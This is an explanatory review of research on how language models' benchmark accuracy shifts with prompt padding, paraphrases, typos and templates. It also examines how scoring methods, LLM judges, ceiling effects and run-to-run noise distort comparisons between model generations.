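- Prompt padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt.
- Prompt augmentation adds text, such as a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing rewrites the question. GPT-4o produced three kinds of paraphrase, which changed the vocabulary, the syntax, or whatever it liked.

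Each word had a 50% chance of being selected for a typo. To check that the questions remained answerable, an LLM judge examined 2,400 examples of the four riskiest word-level changes and found five in which crucial information had been lost or altered. Human experts agreed with the judge on 94% of the cases they also marked.

Padding is the closest of the four to a pure format change. A persona or an emotional appeal can also be part of a template, but it adds content. Word-level changes and paraphrases do not alter the template.

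The main test used six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompts. The models wrote out their answers, and a program extracted the chosen option. For every alteration, Romanou and colleagues averaged the accuracy over the six benchmarks and compared it with the accuracy on the original prompt. The table shows the largest drop in each class, in percentage points.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average of the four |
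|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 |

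These figures are worst cases from single runs, so they are all somewhat too large. The "up to 21%" in the paper's abstract is the padding figure for Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest model in the table, when the prompt was put in quotation marks.

The results for word-level changes support Romanou and colleagues' conclusion. All eight models lost between 6.5 and 9.4 points, and GPT-5 lost almost as much as Llama 3.1-8B. Claude's largest loss, 6.49 points, came from extra spaces inside the question, compared with 4.28 points from typos. Qwen3-4B lost only 2.49 points from the same spaces.

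The padding results do not fit the conclusion. The two commercial models lost less than 2 points, while the open models lost between 5 and 22. Added spaces or line breaks made Claude more accurate, and only the quotation marks lowered its accuracy. A ceiling effect cannot explain the difference, because Claude (78.6%) and GPT-5 (74.0%) both scored lower on the original prompts than the best open model, Qwen3-32B (81.5%).

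These figures are quite uncertain, though. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks to estimate how much each figure depended on the choice of benchmarks. The 95% interval for the padding drop runs from 0.15 to 4.77 points for Claude, from 0 to 10.91 for GPT-5 and from 15.08 to 28.48 for Llama 3.1-8B. Claude and GPT-5 are both clearly steadier than Llama 3.1-8B. It is less certain whether GPT-5 is steadier than Qwen3-32B, whose interval runs from 4.28 to 7.11.

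GPT-5's results on the other classes are odd. It lost up to 5.66 points of accuracy on paraphrases, while no other model lost more than 1.2. It lost a similar amount, between 3.6 and 5.7 points, on ten of the twelve alterations other than padding, and more on the remaining two, typos and missing function words. The ten included a persona, a rewritten question, and a few spaces around punctuation marks. Those spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by 0.2 points and no open model's by more than 1.1.

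It is surprising that such different edits lowered GPT-5's scores by nearly the same amount. GPT-5 may be sensitive to almost any change in the question when it has little opportunity to reason, or something else about these runs may have differed from the run on the original prompts. A single run of each cannot show which explanation is right. The interval for the paraphrase drop, from 0.69 to 12.35 points, also shows that the loss varied widely across benchmarks. In this setting GPT-5 scored below Qwen3-4B on the original prompts, so its results are a poor guide to what it can do with normal reasoning.

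### The same size, one version later

The table also includes Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, two models of the same size from the same developer, released about five months apart in 2024. Of all the pairs in the test, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of a newer version. Romanou and colleagues also ran both models with worked examples in the prompt. The figures are again the largest drops in each class, in points.

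| Class | 3.1-70B, no examples | 3.3-70B, no examples | 3.1-70B, with examples | 3.3-70B, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 10.51 | 6.65 | 16.21 | 4.17 |
| Augmentation | 5.31 | 1.88 | 14.74 | 1.22 |
| Word-level | 7.08 | 7.49 | 5.85 | 6.15 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.01 | 0.88 | 4.25 | 1.55 |

Llama 3.3-70B was less sensitive to padding and added text than the older Llama 3.1-70B, and the difference was much larger when the prompt contained worked examples. With examples, adding a persona lowered Llama 3.1-70B's score by 14.74 points and Llama 3.3-70B's by 0.48. Damaged words hurt both models about equally. Without examples, the average loss across all four classes of change was 5.72 points for the older model and 4.23 for the newer one. Nearly all of that improvement came from smaller losses when the fixed part of the prompt was changed.

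This comparison covers only one pair of models, and their intervals overlap in the tests without examples. On a subset of three benchmarks, the two models' drops from padding were closer, at 11.98 and 10.17 points. Still, the newer model did better with each of the three padding characters, both with and without examples, so the improvement probably isn't due to one bad prompt.

Not all newer small models are more robust. Romanou and colleagues tested three extra models on those three benchmarks, including an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model for which they cite a 2026 technical report. Padding lowered its score by 17.74 points, more than the 15.19 points Llama 3.1-8B lost on the same benchmarks. Gemma 3-4B lost 16.60 points.

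On tasks with longer answers, Romanou and colleagues tested only Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. Padding the prompts lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.05% to 20.47% for Qwen3-32B, the newer model, and from 53.75% to 49.23% for Llama 3.3-70B. Both starting scores look low, since GPT-4 had already scored 92% in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, though with worked examples. The scoring program may have missed some correct answers because of their format. On HumanEval, the models copied split words from the prompt into their code, which then failed to run. With word-level changes, Llama 3.3-70B's score fell from 47.56% to 1.83%.

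### From average drops to single answers

A small average drop can hide many changed answers. Romanou and colleagues therefore divided the variation in a model's marks into a part due to the questions and a part due to the prompt. Let $p_j$ be the share of prompt versions under which the model answers question $j$ correctly, and $\bar{p}$ the average of $p_j$ over all $N$ questions. The two parts are

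$$V_{\text{item}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_j-\bar{p})^2, \qquad V_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j(1-p_j)$$

and they add up to the total variance, $\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$. If the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, $p_j$ is 1 or 0 and the question adds nothing to $V_{\text{prompt}}$. It adds most when the model is right under half of the versions. The brittleness score is the prompt's share of the total:

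$$\Pi = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

For a model's overall score, Romanou and colleagues added up each part over the benchmarks before dividing.

Two models can both average 80% on 100 questions and have different brittleness scores. If a model gets the same 80 right under every version, its score is 0. If it always gets 60 right and gets each of the other 40 right half the time, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ is 0.10 out of a total of 0.16, and its score is 62.5%.

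If we pick two versions at random, the chance that they get different marks on question $j$ is $2p_j(1-p_j)$. The average item-flip rate is therefore about twice $V_{\text{prompt}}$, or 20% in the second example.

Romanou and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares can be converted into approximate flip rates, the percentage of questions marked differently between two versions of the prompt. Llama 3.3-70B, an open model, averages roughly 64% across the altered prompts, so a share of one half would give a flip rate of about 23%. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model, averages 77%, so a share of one quarter would give about 9%. By this estimate the commercial model is much steadier, but its flip rate is still far higher than its average drop of 2.58 points might suggest.

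These figures reflect more than the template, because the prompt versions included typos and paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so $V_{\text{prompt}}$ also contains run-to-run noise, and they treat it as an upper limit for that reason. The score depends on which alterations are tested, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

A single alteration to the prompt changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Template-like changes affected the ranking most. Without worked examples, the average ranking correlation with the original prompts was 0.63 for added line breaks and 0.67 for quotation marks, compared with 0.82 for typos. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six would lower the correlation only from 1 to 0.94. The calculation left out Claude and GPT-5, so it does not show whether the commercial models' rankings are more stable.

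Romanou and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering makes a model less sensitive to damaged prompts. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain of thought, an instruction to work through the problem step by step. With chain of thought, damaged prompts lowered the score by an average of 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 without it. The difference was statistically significant over some 250,000 answers but too small to matter much in practice. A judge model also rated the written reasoning slightly lower when the prompt was damaged, which may be why reasoning did not help more. The test used only typos, missing function words and extra spaces, so it doesn't show how reasoning affects template dependence.

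Without chain of thought, Claude's accuracy on undamaged prompts was 92.00% in this test, compared with 78.64% in the main one. Part of the gap may come from pooling all questions instead of averaging the six benchmarks equally. The gap probably also arose because Romanou and colleagues excluded questions when their program could not extract an answer from the model's reply. If the main test counted such replies as wrong, some of its accuracy drops reflect how the model formatted its reply rather than which option it chose.

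## Scoring method: the same models scored in two ways

When a program cannot find the answer in a reply, researchers must either count the reply as wrong or leave it out. Either choice affects how much the model seems to depend on its template. In November 2025 Hua and colleagues argued that much of the reported template dependence came from such programs and from log-likelihood scoring, the two methods behind most of the early evidence. When they scored the same models with an LLM judge instead, most of the variation across templates disappeared. If they are right, a comparison of older and newer models may partly measure how well each generation's replies suit the scoring method.

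### A correct answer marked wrong

Template 3 numbers the options and specifies the reply format "My choice is [number]". Given the question about the planet closest to the Sun, a model might reply, "Mercury orbits closest to the Sun, so my choice is 2."

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists the patterns that one real extraction program searches for in multiple-choice replies. They include "answer: B", "the answer is B", a line consisting only of "B)" and a line starting with "B.". The reply about Mercury contains none of these, so a test using only this program would give it no credit.

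An LLM judge that compares only the final choice with the correct answer (option 2, Mercury) reports a match.

Under template 1, the same model might reply "B. Mercury", which both methods mark correct. The model chose Mercury both times, but the program records an item flip. If every reply to template 3 took the form "my choice is 2", the program would score that template at zero, however many of the choices were correct.

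This program wasn't written for template 3, and the researchers who use it let a language model's reading of the reply override the program's result. But a single rule often has to handle very different replies. Hua and colleagues ask for "I have chosen option [choice]" in one template, "Your choice: [option]" in another, and "The answer is [choice]" in a third. Only the last fits the patterns above.

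The rule for extracting answers can change a score greatly even when the replies stay the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book of measurements, Verma (2026) used three rules to score the same Qwen3-8B replies to 1,319 school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which searched for phrases such as "answer is" and for equals signs, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

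### Six benchmarks under a judge

Hua and colleagues tested seven models released between 2024 and April 2025. Four were open, and the other three came from the GPT and Gemini families. They used twelve prompt templates for each benchmark, and the conventional scoring method depended on the task.

| Benchmark | Task | Conventional scoring |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA, GPQA Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions, from school level to graduate level | Log-likelihood, or a rule that looks for the option |
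| NarrativeQA | Short answers about a story | Word overlap with the correct answer |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | A rule that extracts the marked final answer and checks whether it is equivalent to the correct one |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | None, judge only |

SimpleQA therefore says nothing about the difference between the methods, which leaves five benchmarks for the comparison.

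The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the twelve templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the judge. A standard deviation is at most half the range, so the conventional scores on the best and worst templates must have differed by at least 56 points. The average correlation between the templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 with conventional scoring to 0.92 with the judge. An average of 0.92 would result if two in five pairs of templates differed by one swap of neighbouring models (a correlation of 0.8) and the rest agreed completely.

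Word overlap has a different weakness. For NarrativeQA, the conventional score combines precision $P$, the share of the reply's words that also occur in the correct answer, with recall $R$, the share of the correct answer's words that occur in the reply:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches. Both $P$ and $R$ are 0.5, so a correct answer gets half marks. The twelve NarrativeQA templates make such differences in style likely. One presents the question as part of a quiz show, another as part of a legal deposition.

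On MATH, scores were stable with both methods. This fits Hua and colleagues' explanation, because a rule that recognizes equivalent answers misses fewer correct ones. The scores may also have been steadier because the test was milder. The MATH prompts included worked examples, which show the model how to present its answer, and the wording of the twelve templates varied only in short pieces of text such as "Problem" and "Solution". Some templates had identical text and differed only in the worked examples.

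### Two changes at once

For multiple choice, switching from log-likelihood scoring to a judge also changes how researchers obtain the answer, because the judge reads a finished reply, which may include some reasoning before the choice. A steadier score could come from more lenient marking, from letting the model write, or from both. This problem does not arise on NarrativeQA and MATH, where both methods mark written replies.

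Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, had already compared probabilities with written answers on MMLU. They told four instruction-tuned models to reply with a single letter, then scored the answers in two ways. The first took the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply, and the second used a small model they had trained to read the choice from the written text. They also reordered the options and used entropy to measure how much each model's answers varied. Entropy is 0 if the answer never changes.

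| Model | Accuracy from probabilities | Accuracy from written answers | Questions where the two disagree | Entropy from probabilities | Entropy from written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

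The written answers were steadier wherever the two methods often disagreed. Mistral usually began its reply with the option letter, as instructed, and for it the choice of method made almost no difference. Gemma tended to begin with "Answer:" and the Llama 2 models with a space, so Wang and colleagues also read the probabilities one or two positions later. That helped slightly, but the written answers were still steadier.

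Wang and colleagues reordered the options, added typos and swapped words, none of which changes the template. But *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the prompt format also affects the probabilities for the first word or symbol of the reply more than it affects the written answer.

Log-likelihood scoring can work well if it checks the position where the option letter appears. Verma ran Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got 75.8% from probabilities with a plain prompt, close to the 75.2% and 77.2% from written replies. When he put the prompt into the model's chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's, the probability score fell to 21.1%, a little below chance. The scorer checked for the option letter in the first position of the reply, but the letter did not reliably appear there in the chat format.

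Scoring by probabilities with the chat template, rather than scoring written replies, lowered Qwen3-14B's score by 56 points, Llama 3.1 8B's by 12.6 and Mistral 7B's by 1.6. Verma did not establish why the gaps differed. Qwen3 is the newest of the three and had the largest gap, so an unsuitable scoring method can make a newer model look far more fragile than an older one. Three models are too few to tell whether this happens regularly.

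### Was the old belief wrong about old models too?

Hua and colleagues concluded that modern models are more robust to the template than people had believed. This conclusion compares models with what people believed about them, so it would hold even if models had not changed. The main experiment cannot show a trend, because the oldest of its seven models dates from 2024.

An appendix reports the same comparison for two models from 2023. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across templates.

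| Model | Mean, conventional | Standard deviation, conventional | Mean, judge | Standard deviation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.1% | 14.1 points | 55.9% | 1.8 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 61.3% | 3.9 points | 62.9% | 1.0 point |

These older models were also fairly steady across templates when a judge scored their answers. Hua and colleagues took this as evidence that most of the sensitivity to templates had come from the scoring, so recent models had not fixed it. Llama-2's mean score also rose by almost 19 points, which suggests that the conventional method had been missing many correct answers.

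The choice of scoring method can reverse the comparison between generations. With conventional scoring, Gemma-2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is 28 points, twice that of the older Llama-2. With the judge, Gemma-2's is 0.5 points, less than a third of Llama-2's 1.8. The appendix table does not name its benchmark, so the two models may not have answered the same questions. Two small models from 2023 are also weak evidence about a generation. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a smaller spread in newer models reflects a change in the models' knowledge or chosen answers. Part of the smaller spread may come from newer models presenting their answers in the form the scorer accepts.

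### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Small deviations can hide changed answers. For example, Gemma-2's mark depended on the template for seven of 50 ARC-Challenge questions. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The marks were the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but only for 52% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice sets.

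These figures give a rough item-flip rate. Twelve templates form 66 pairs. If eleven templates agree on a question and one differs, the two templates give different marks in 11 of the 66 pairs, or 17%. If the templates split six to six, the marks differ in 36 pairs, or 55%. Every question without full agreement lies between these limits. The average flip rate between two templates was therefore between 4.5% and 15% overall, and between 8% and 26% on GPQA Diamond.

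Some of these flips may be run-to-run noise, and changes from one wrong answer to another are not counted. The human marks therefore support Hua and colleagues' claim about average accuracy much better than they support any claim that individual answers are stable.

One number in the preprint conflicts with the small deviation. Hua and colleagues give a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for Gemma-2. For $n$ values with standard deviation $\sigma$, the range is greatest when one value lies at each end and all the others lie exactly in the middle, which gives

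$$\text{range} \le \sigma\sqrt{2n}$$

The range of 0.17 and the standard deviation of 0.005 cannot describe the same twelve scores, because twelve scores with that deviation can have a range of at most about 0.025. A misplaced decimal point is one possible explanation, since a range of 0.017 would fit.

### How reliable is the judge?

A judge could also produce steady scores by being careless. If it accepted nearly every reply, all templates would score about the same. The students' marks are a check on this. Hua and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

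$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

| Benchmark | Among the students | Judge against the students' majority |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.986 | 0.979 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.908 | 0.978 |
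| NarrativeQA | 0.687 | 0.670 |
| MATH | 0.894 | 0.856 |
| SimpleQA | 0.781 | 0.985 |
| All | 0.901 | 0.925 |

The judge is very reliable on multiple-choice questions because it is given the correct option and only has to find the model's choice. NarrativeQA is harder to score, for people as well as for the judge, because two readers may disagree about whether a short phrase captures the answer. Small differences between templates are therefore less trustworthy on NarrativeQA.

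Hua and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a second judge. Gemini's standard deviation was 0.5 points with one judge and 2.0 with the other. Both are far below 28, so the main finding holds. But the 1.5-point difference between the judges is larger than the 1.3-point difference between Llama-2 and Gemma-2 under judge scoring. When differences are this small, a study needs to use the same judge for every model, and even then a small advantage for the newer model could depend on the choice of judge.

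A judge is also a language model with a prompt of its own. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, replied to Hua and colleagues by asking how much the judge itself depends on wording. They gave 25 judges 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is true, rating a summary's coherence from one to five, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two responses. Each judge saw every item under two differently worded instructions, twice under each. The cost of rewording is then

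$$\Delta = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}$$

If a judge gives the same judgment on 98% of items when the prompt is identical and on 93% when the wording changes, $\Delta$ is −5 points. This measure is less informative for a judge that often changes its judgment on an identical prompt, because rewording can lower its agreement only a little further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion where agreement between repeats was below 90%.

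Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect passed the researchers' declared threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest for coherence ratings, about three times as large as on the next task. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after review, partly because one instruction had reversed the meaning of the two answers, which made a consistent judge look inconsistent.

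*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) includes a smaller test of GPT-4o-mini, which Hua and colleagues had used as their second judge. The model was asked which of two responses was better, and its majority verdict stayed the same on eight of ten questions when the instruction was reworded.

These results apply only partly to Hua and colleagues' study. Neither test gave the judge a correct answer to compare with, which makes judging much harder. That study also used one judging prompt for all twelve templates of a benchmark, so a different wording might have raised or lowered all twelve scores together. It would matter more if the judge treated "My choice is 2" differently from "I have chosen option 2". The human marks, which cover replies to all twelve templates, suggest that this happened little, if at all, on multiple choice.

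Test software usually limits the length of a reply, and a judge cannot recover an answer that the model never wrote. When Verma allowed Qwen3-8B 256 tokens (word pieces) per mathematics problem, the limit cut off 59.2% of replies and accuracy was 51.55%. With 512 tokens, accuracy was 92.04%. A template that encourages longer explanations could therefore lower a model's score under any scoring method.

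### When a wrong format is a real failure

Hua and colleagues treat a correct answer in an unexpected form as correct. That is reasonable if the test is meant to measure knowledge. But many applications pass the reply to another program, which may accept only a number and reject "It's Mercury, of course". A judge would mark that reply correct even though the application couldn't use it.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts a reply as wrong if its scoring program cannot extract an answer, partly because following the requested format is itself a skill. The program first looks for the requested format and then tries several common phrasings, in English and Korean. After improvements to the Korean part, extraction failed on fewer than 15% of replies for every model. A check of 160 failures found only two in which the program had missed a valid answer. A carefully built extraction rule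 can therefore avoid most of the errors that Hua and colleagues describe.

What the template asked for determines whether a format error is the model's or the scorer's. Template 3 requests the form "My choice is 2", so if a scoring program misses that reply, the error is in the program. If a reply names the planet without giving the number, the model has not followed the instruction. Conventional scoring can mark both replies wrong, and a judge will probably mark both right, so neither score separates the two cases. Reporting accuracy alongside the share of replies in the requested format would separate them.

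Several recent tests combine the methods. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that also take images, applies a rule first and uses GPT-4o mini only when the rule finds no option letter. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared both methods against 1,200 human annotations and chose an LLM judge for its evaluation, even though the prompts in that comparison ended by asking for "the answer is X". Combining the methods reduces the number of missed answers, but it also hides failures to follow the format unless researchers report how often the rule found no answer.

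### Differences that remain under a judge

Better scoring does not remove every effect of the prompt. Cao and colleagues also used an LLM judge, and they found large gaps between paraphrases of users' requests. Their judge assessed quality without a correct answer to compare with, so the gaps do not contradict Hua and colleagues' results on fixed templates. However, the gaps do mean that those results should not be extended to every kind of prompt sensitivity.

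*ReliableEval* (2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion than Hua and colleagues do about models of similar age. It reports "substantial prompt sensitivity" in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and proposes a way to estimate how many versions of a prompt a test needs before its results are reliable. No one seems to have repeated Hua and colleagues' comparison on models from 2026 yet.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, cite Hua and colleagues among the evidence that small changes in phrasing can shift performance substantially, though Hua and colleagues argue nearly the opposite. Their own experiment is a tougher test of consistency. They rewrote each multiple-choice question as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a gap and an open question, with three paraphrases of each form. A rule scored the multiple-choice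 and true-or-false replies where it could, and a panel of three LLM judges scored the rest. On a sample of 200 replies, the automatic scores agreed with human markers 95.33% of the time.

A model counted as solving a form of a question if it answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved all four forms of only 12.08% of the questions. Training it on questions in all four forms raised this to 19.61%. Removing the answer options makes a question harder, so much of the inconsistency reflects a change in the task and not just in the template. The judges accepted correct answers in any wording, so rigid answer matching cannot explain most of the inconsistency.

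## Ceiling effects, noise and other errors in comparing generations

Even with a perfect scorer, a comparison between an old model and a new one can be misleading. The new model usually scores higher overall, may have been trained on the test questions, and often runs with different settings. Some of these differences make newer models look less sensitive to the prompt template than they are, and others make them look more sensitive.

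### Scores near 100%

When a model answers nearly every question by a wide margin, a template that makes the questions slightly harder changes few answers. The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ show the size of this ceiling effect:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model with 60% accuracy has log-odds of 0.41, and one with 97% accuracy has log-odds of 3.48. If a clumsy template lowers both log-odds by 0.5, the first model's accuracy falls to about 48% and the second's to about 95%. The better model looks far more robust because it loses 2 points rather than 12, although the drop in log-odds is the same.

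Changing the scale can reverse a published conclusion. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reword MMLU questions, keeping the instruction and answer options the same. They tested paraphrased questions, not templates, but the problem of scale is the same for both. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from their accuracies.

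| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop in points | Share of correct answers lost | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.68% | 67.53% | 2.15 | 3.1% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.96% | 72.37% | 2.59 | 3.5% | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 83.88% | 81.46% | 2.42 | 2.9% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.63% | 84.30% | 2.33 | 2.7% | 0.19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.56% | 88.35% | 2.21 | 2.4% | 0.24 |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues measured sensitivity to rewording as the share of correct answers lost, and concluded that newer models are less sensitive. That share fell from 3.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.4% for GPT-5-mini, but the drop in log-odds nearly doubled.

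The right scale depends on how rewording lowers accuracy. If it makes every question a little harder, log-odds give the fairer comparison. If it spoils a fixed 3% of the questions, every model loses about 3% of its correct answers, and log-odds exaggerate the best model's loss. The similar losses in points look more like the second case. However, Cohen-Inger and colleagues had checked the rewordings and corrected the 1–2% that were faulty, so the table alone isn't enough to decide between the two cases.

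The ceiling can also make a new model look worse. Romanou and colleagues measure the prompt's effect as a share of the total variance in a model's marks, and that total shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose an old model scores 60%, and the prompt accounts for 0.06 of its total variance of 0.24. A new model scores 95%, and the prompt accounts for 0.019 of its total variance of 0.0475. The flip rate falls from 12% to about 4%, but the prompt's share of the variance rises from 25% to 40%. Romanou and colleagues found shares above one half on MMLU and GPQA. They suspected that many models had reached a similar level on these tests and differed mainly in robustness.

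*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The study gave eight open models an average of 20 rewordings of each question and counted how many questions each model lost under at least one rewording and how many it gained. Strong models lost more than they gained, and the net loss correlated with the original score at 0.98. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points but lose up to 94.8.

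As a check, researchers can compare models on questions of matched difficulty. They run both models several times with an ordinary prompt, choose for each model the questions it gets right about 60% of the time, and then change the template. The baseline has to come from new runs, because scores from the runs used to choose the questions include some lucky answers and will fall on the next run even with the same prompt.

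A very large test helps too, because a small error rate then still leaves many errors to compare. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a short list contained a given item. Combining 2,880 templates with every order of the items gave 8.7 million prompts per model. Llama-3.1-70B and the later Llama-3.3-70B both scored about 99.5%, with roughly 46,000 errors each. But the newer model reported absent items as present about twice as often (roughly 0.07% of the time against 0.03%), a difference that a test of 1,000 questions would not have shown.

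### Noise that looks like template dependence

Repeated runs of one prompt rarely give exactly the same score. Suppose a model's accuracy has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point and the template has no effect. Testing twelve templates then amounts to running the same test twelve times. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gap between the best and worst of $n$ runs is

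$$E[\text{spread}] = d_n\,\sigma$$

where $d_n$ is 1.13 for 2 runs, 3.26 for 12, 4.09 for 30 and 5.02 for 100. Twelve templates would therefore show a spread of about 3.3 points in a model that doesn't depend on the template at all.

A run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point in accuracy is realistic. If a share $F$ of the marks changes when researchers repeat the same prompt, the standard deviation on $N$ questions is $\sqrt{F/2N}$. With 500 questions and 10% of marks changing, that is 1 point.

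Noise widens every model's spread, and so tends to hide improvement. Suppose templates alone give an old model a standard deviation of 2 points and a new model none, and both have 1 point of noise. Over twelve templates the expected spreads are 7.3 and 3.3 points. The new model looks a little less than half as dependent, when in fact it isn't dependent at all. To correct for this, researchers can run each template $R$ times, average the runs, and subtract the noise that remains:

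$$\sigma^2_{\text{template}} = \sigma^2_{\text{observed}} - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

Item flips allow a similar correction. Let $p_{aj}$ be the probability that the model answers question $j$ correctly under template $a$, and let $F_{\text{repeat}}$ be the flip rate between repeats of the same prompt, averaged over templates $a$ and $b$. Then, on average,

$$F_{ab}-F_{\text{repeat}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(p_{aj}-p_{bj})^2$$

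The right-hand side is zero if changing the template leaves every probability unchanged. If 9% of marks flip between templates and 6% flip between repeats, only the 3-percentage-point difference is evidence of template dependence.

Noise has to be measured separately for each model because it varies so much between them. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran several models through the same programming contests three times and gave them Elo ratings. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1,832 in one run and 1,483 in another, while Kimi K2 stayed between 1,919 and 1,948. Noise also depends on what is being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the quality of ideas to the prompt and 11% to repeated sampling. For the number of ideas, the figures are 4% and 34%.

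A template effect is easier to believe when the study also reports the noise. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), an LLM judge's agreement with the reference marks changed by at most 0.6 points across three settings of temperature, which controls randomness in word choice. Changing the structure of the judge's prompt changed agreement by more than 5 points. But when *AgentJudgeBench* tested another judge with another model, the size of the effect changed, and on hard queries its direction did too.

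Statistics that take the worst of many single runs deserve the most suspicion. On GSM8K, Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 38.0% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered every version of it correctly. Chance errors could produce much of that fall. A model with a 5% chance of error on each answer, whatever the wording, would get 14 answers in a row right on 49% of questions and 21 in a row on 34%. Adding rewordings also makes more questions look unstable. A single rewording revealed 30% of the unstable questions that the full set did, and ten revealed 93%.

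Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that repeats of a prompt should give the same answer, but noise may still affect the comparison between wordings. When two continuations are almost equally likely, any edit to the prompt can change which one the model picks, much as a new random draw would. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls lowering the temperature or fixing the random seed "brittle" for a similar reason, and recommends averaging over repeated answers.

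Wang also shows how much precision researchers gain by comparing models question by question. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the answers by problem or averaging over runs alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

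For two templates and one model, McNemar's test uses the same idea. If $b$ questions go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 60 losses and 40 gains it is 4, so a drop of 2 points on 1,000 questions just passes. Noise adds to $b$ and $c$ about equally, which makes a real drop harder to detect but doesn't create a false one on average. A significant drop in the old model and an insignificant one in the new model still do not show that the two drops differ. That requires a test of the difference between the drops.

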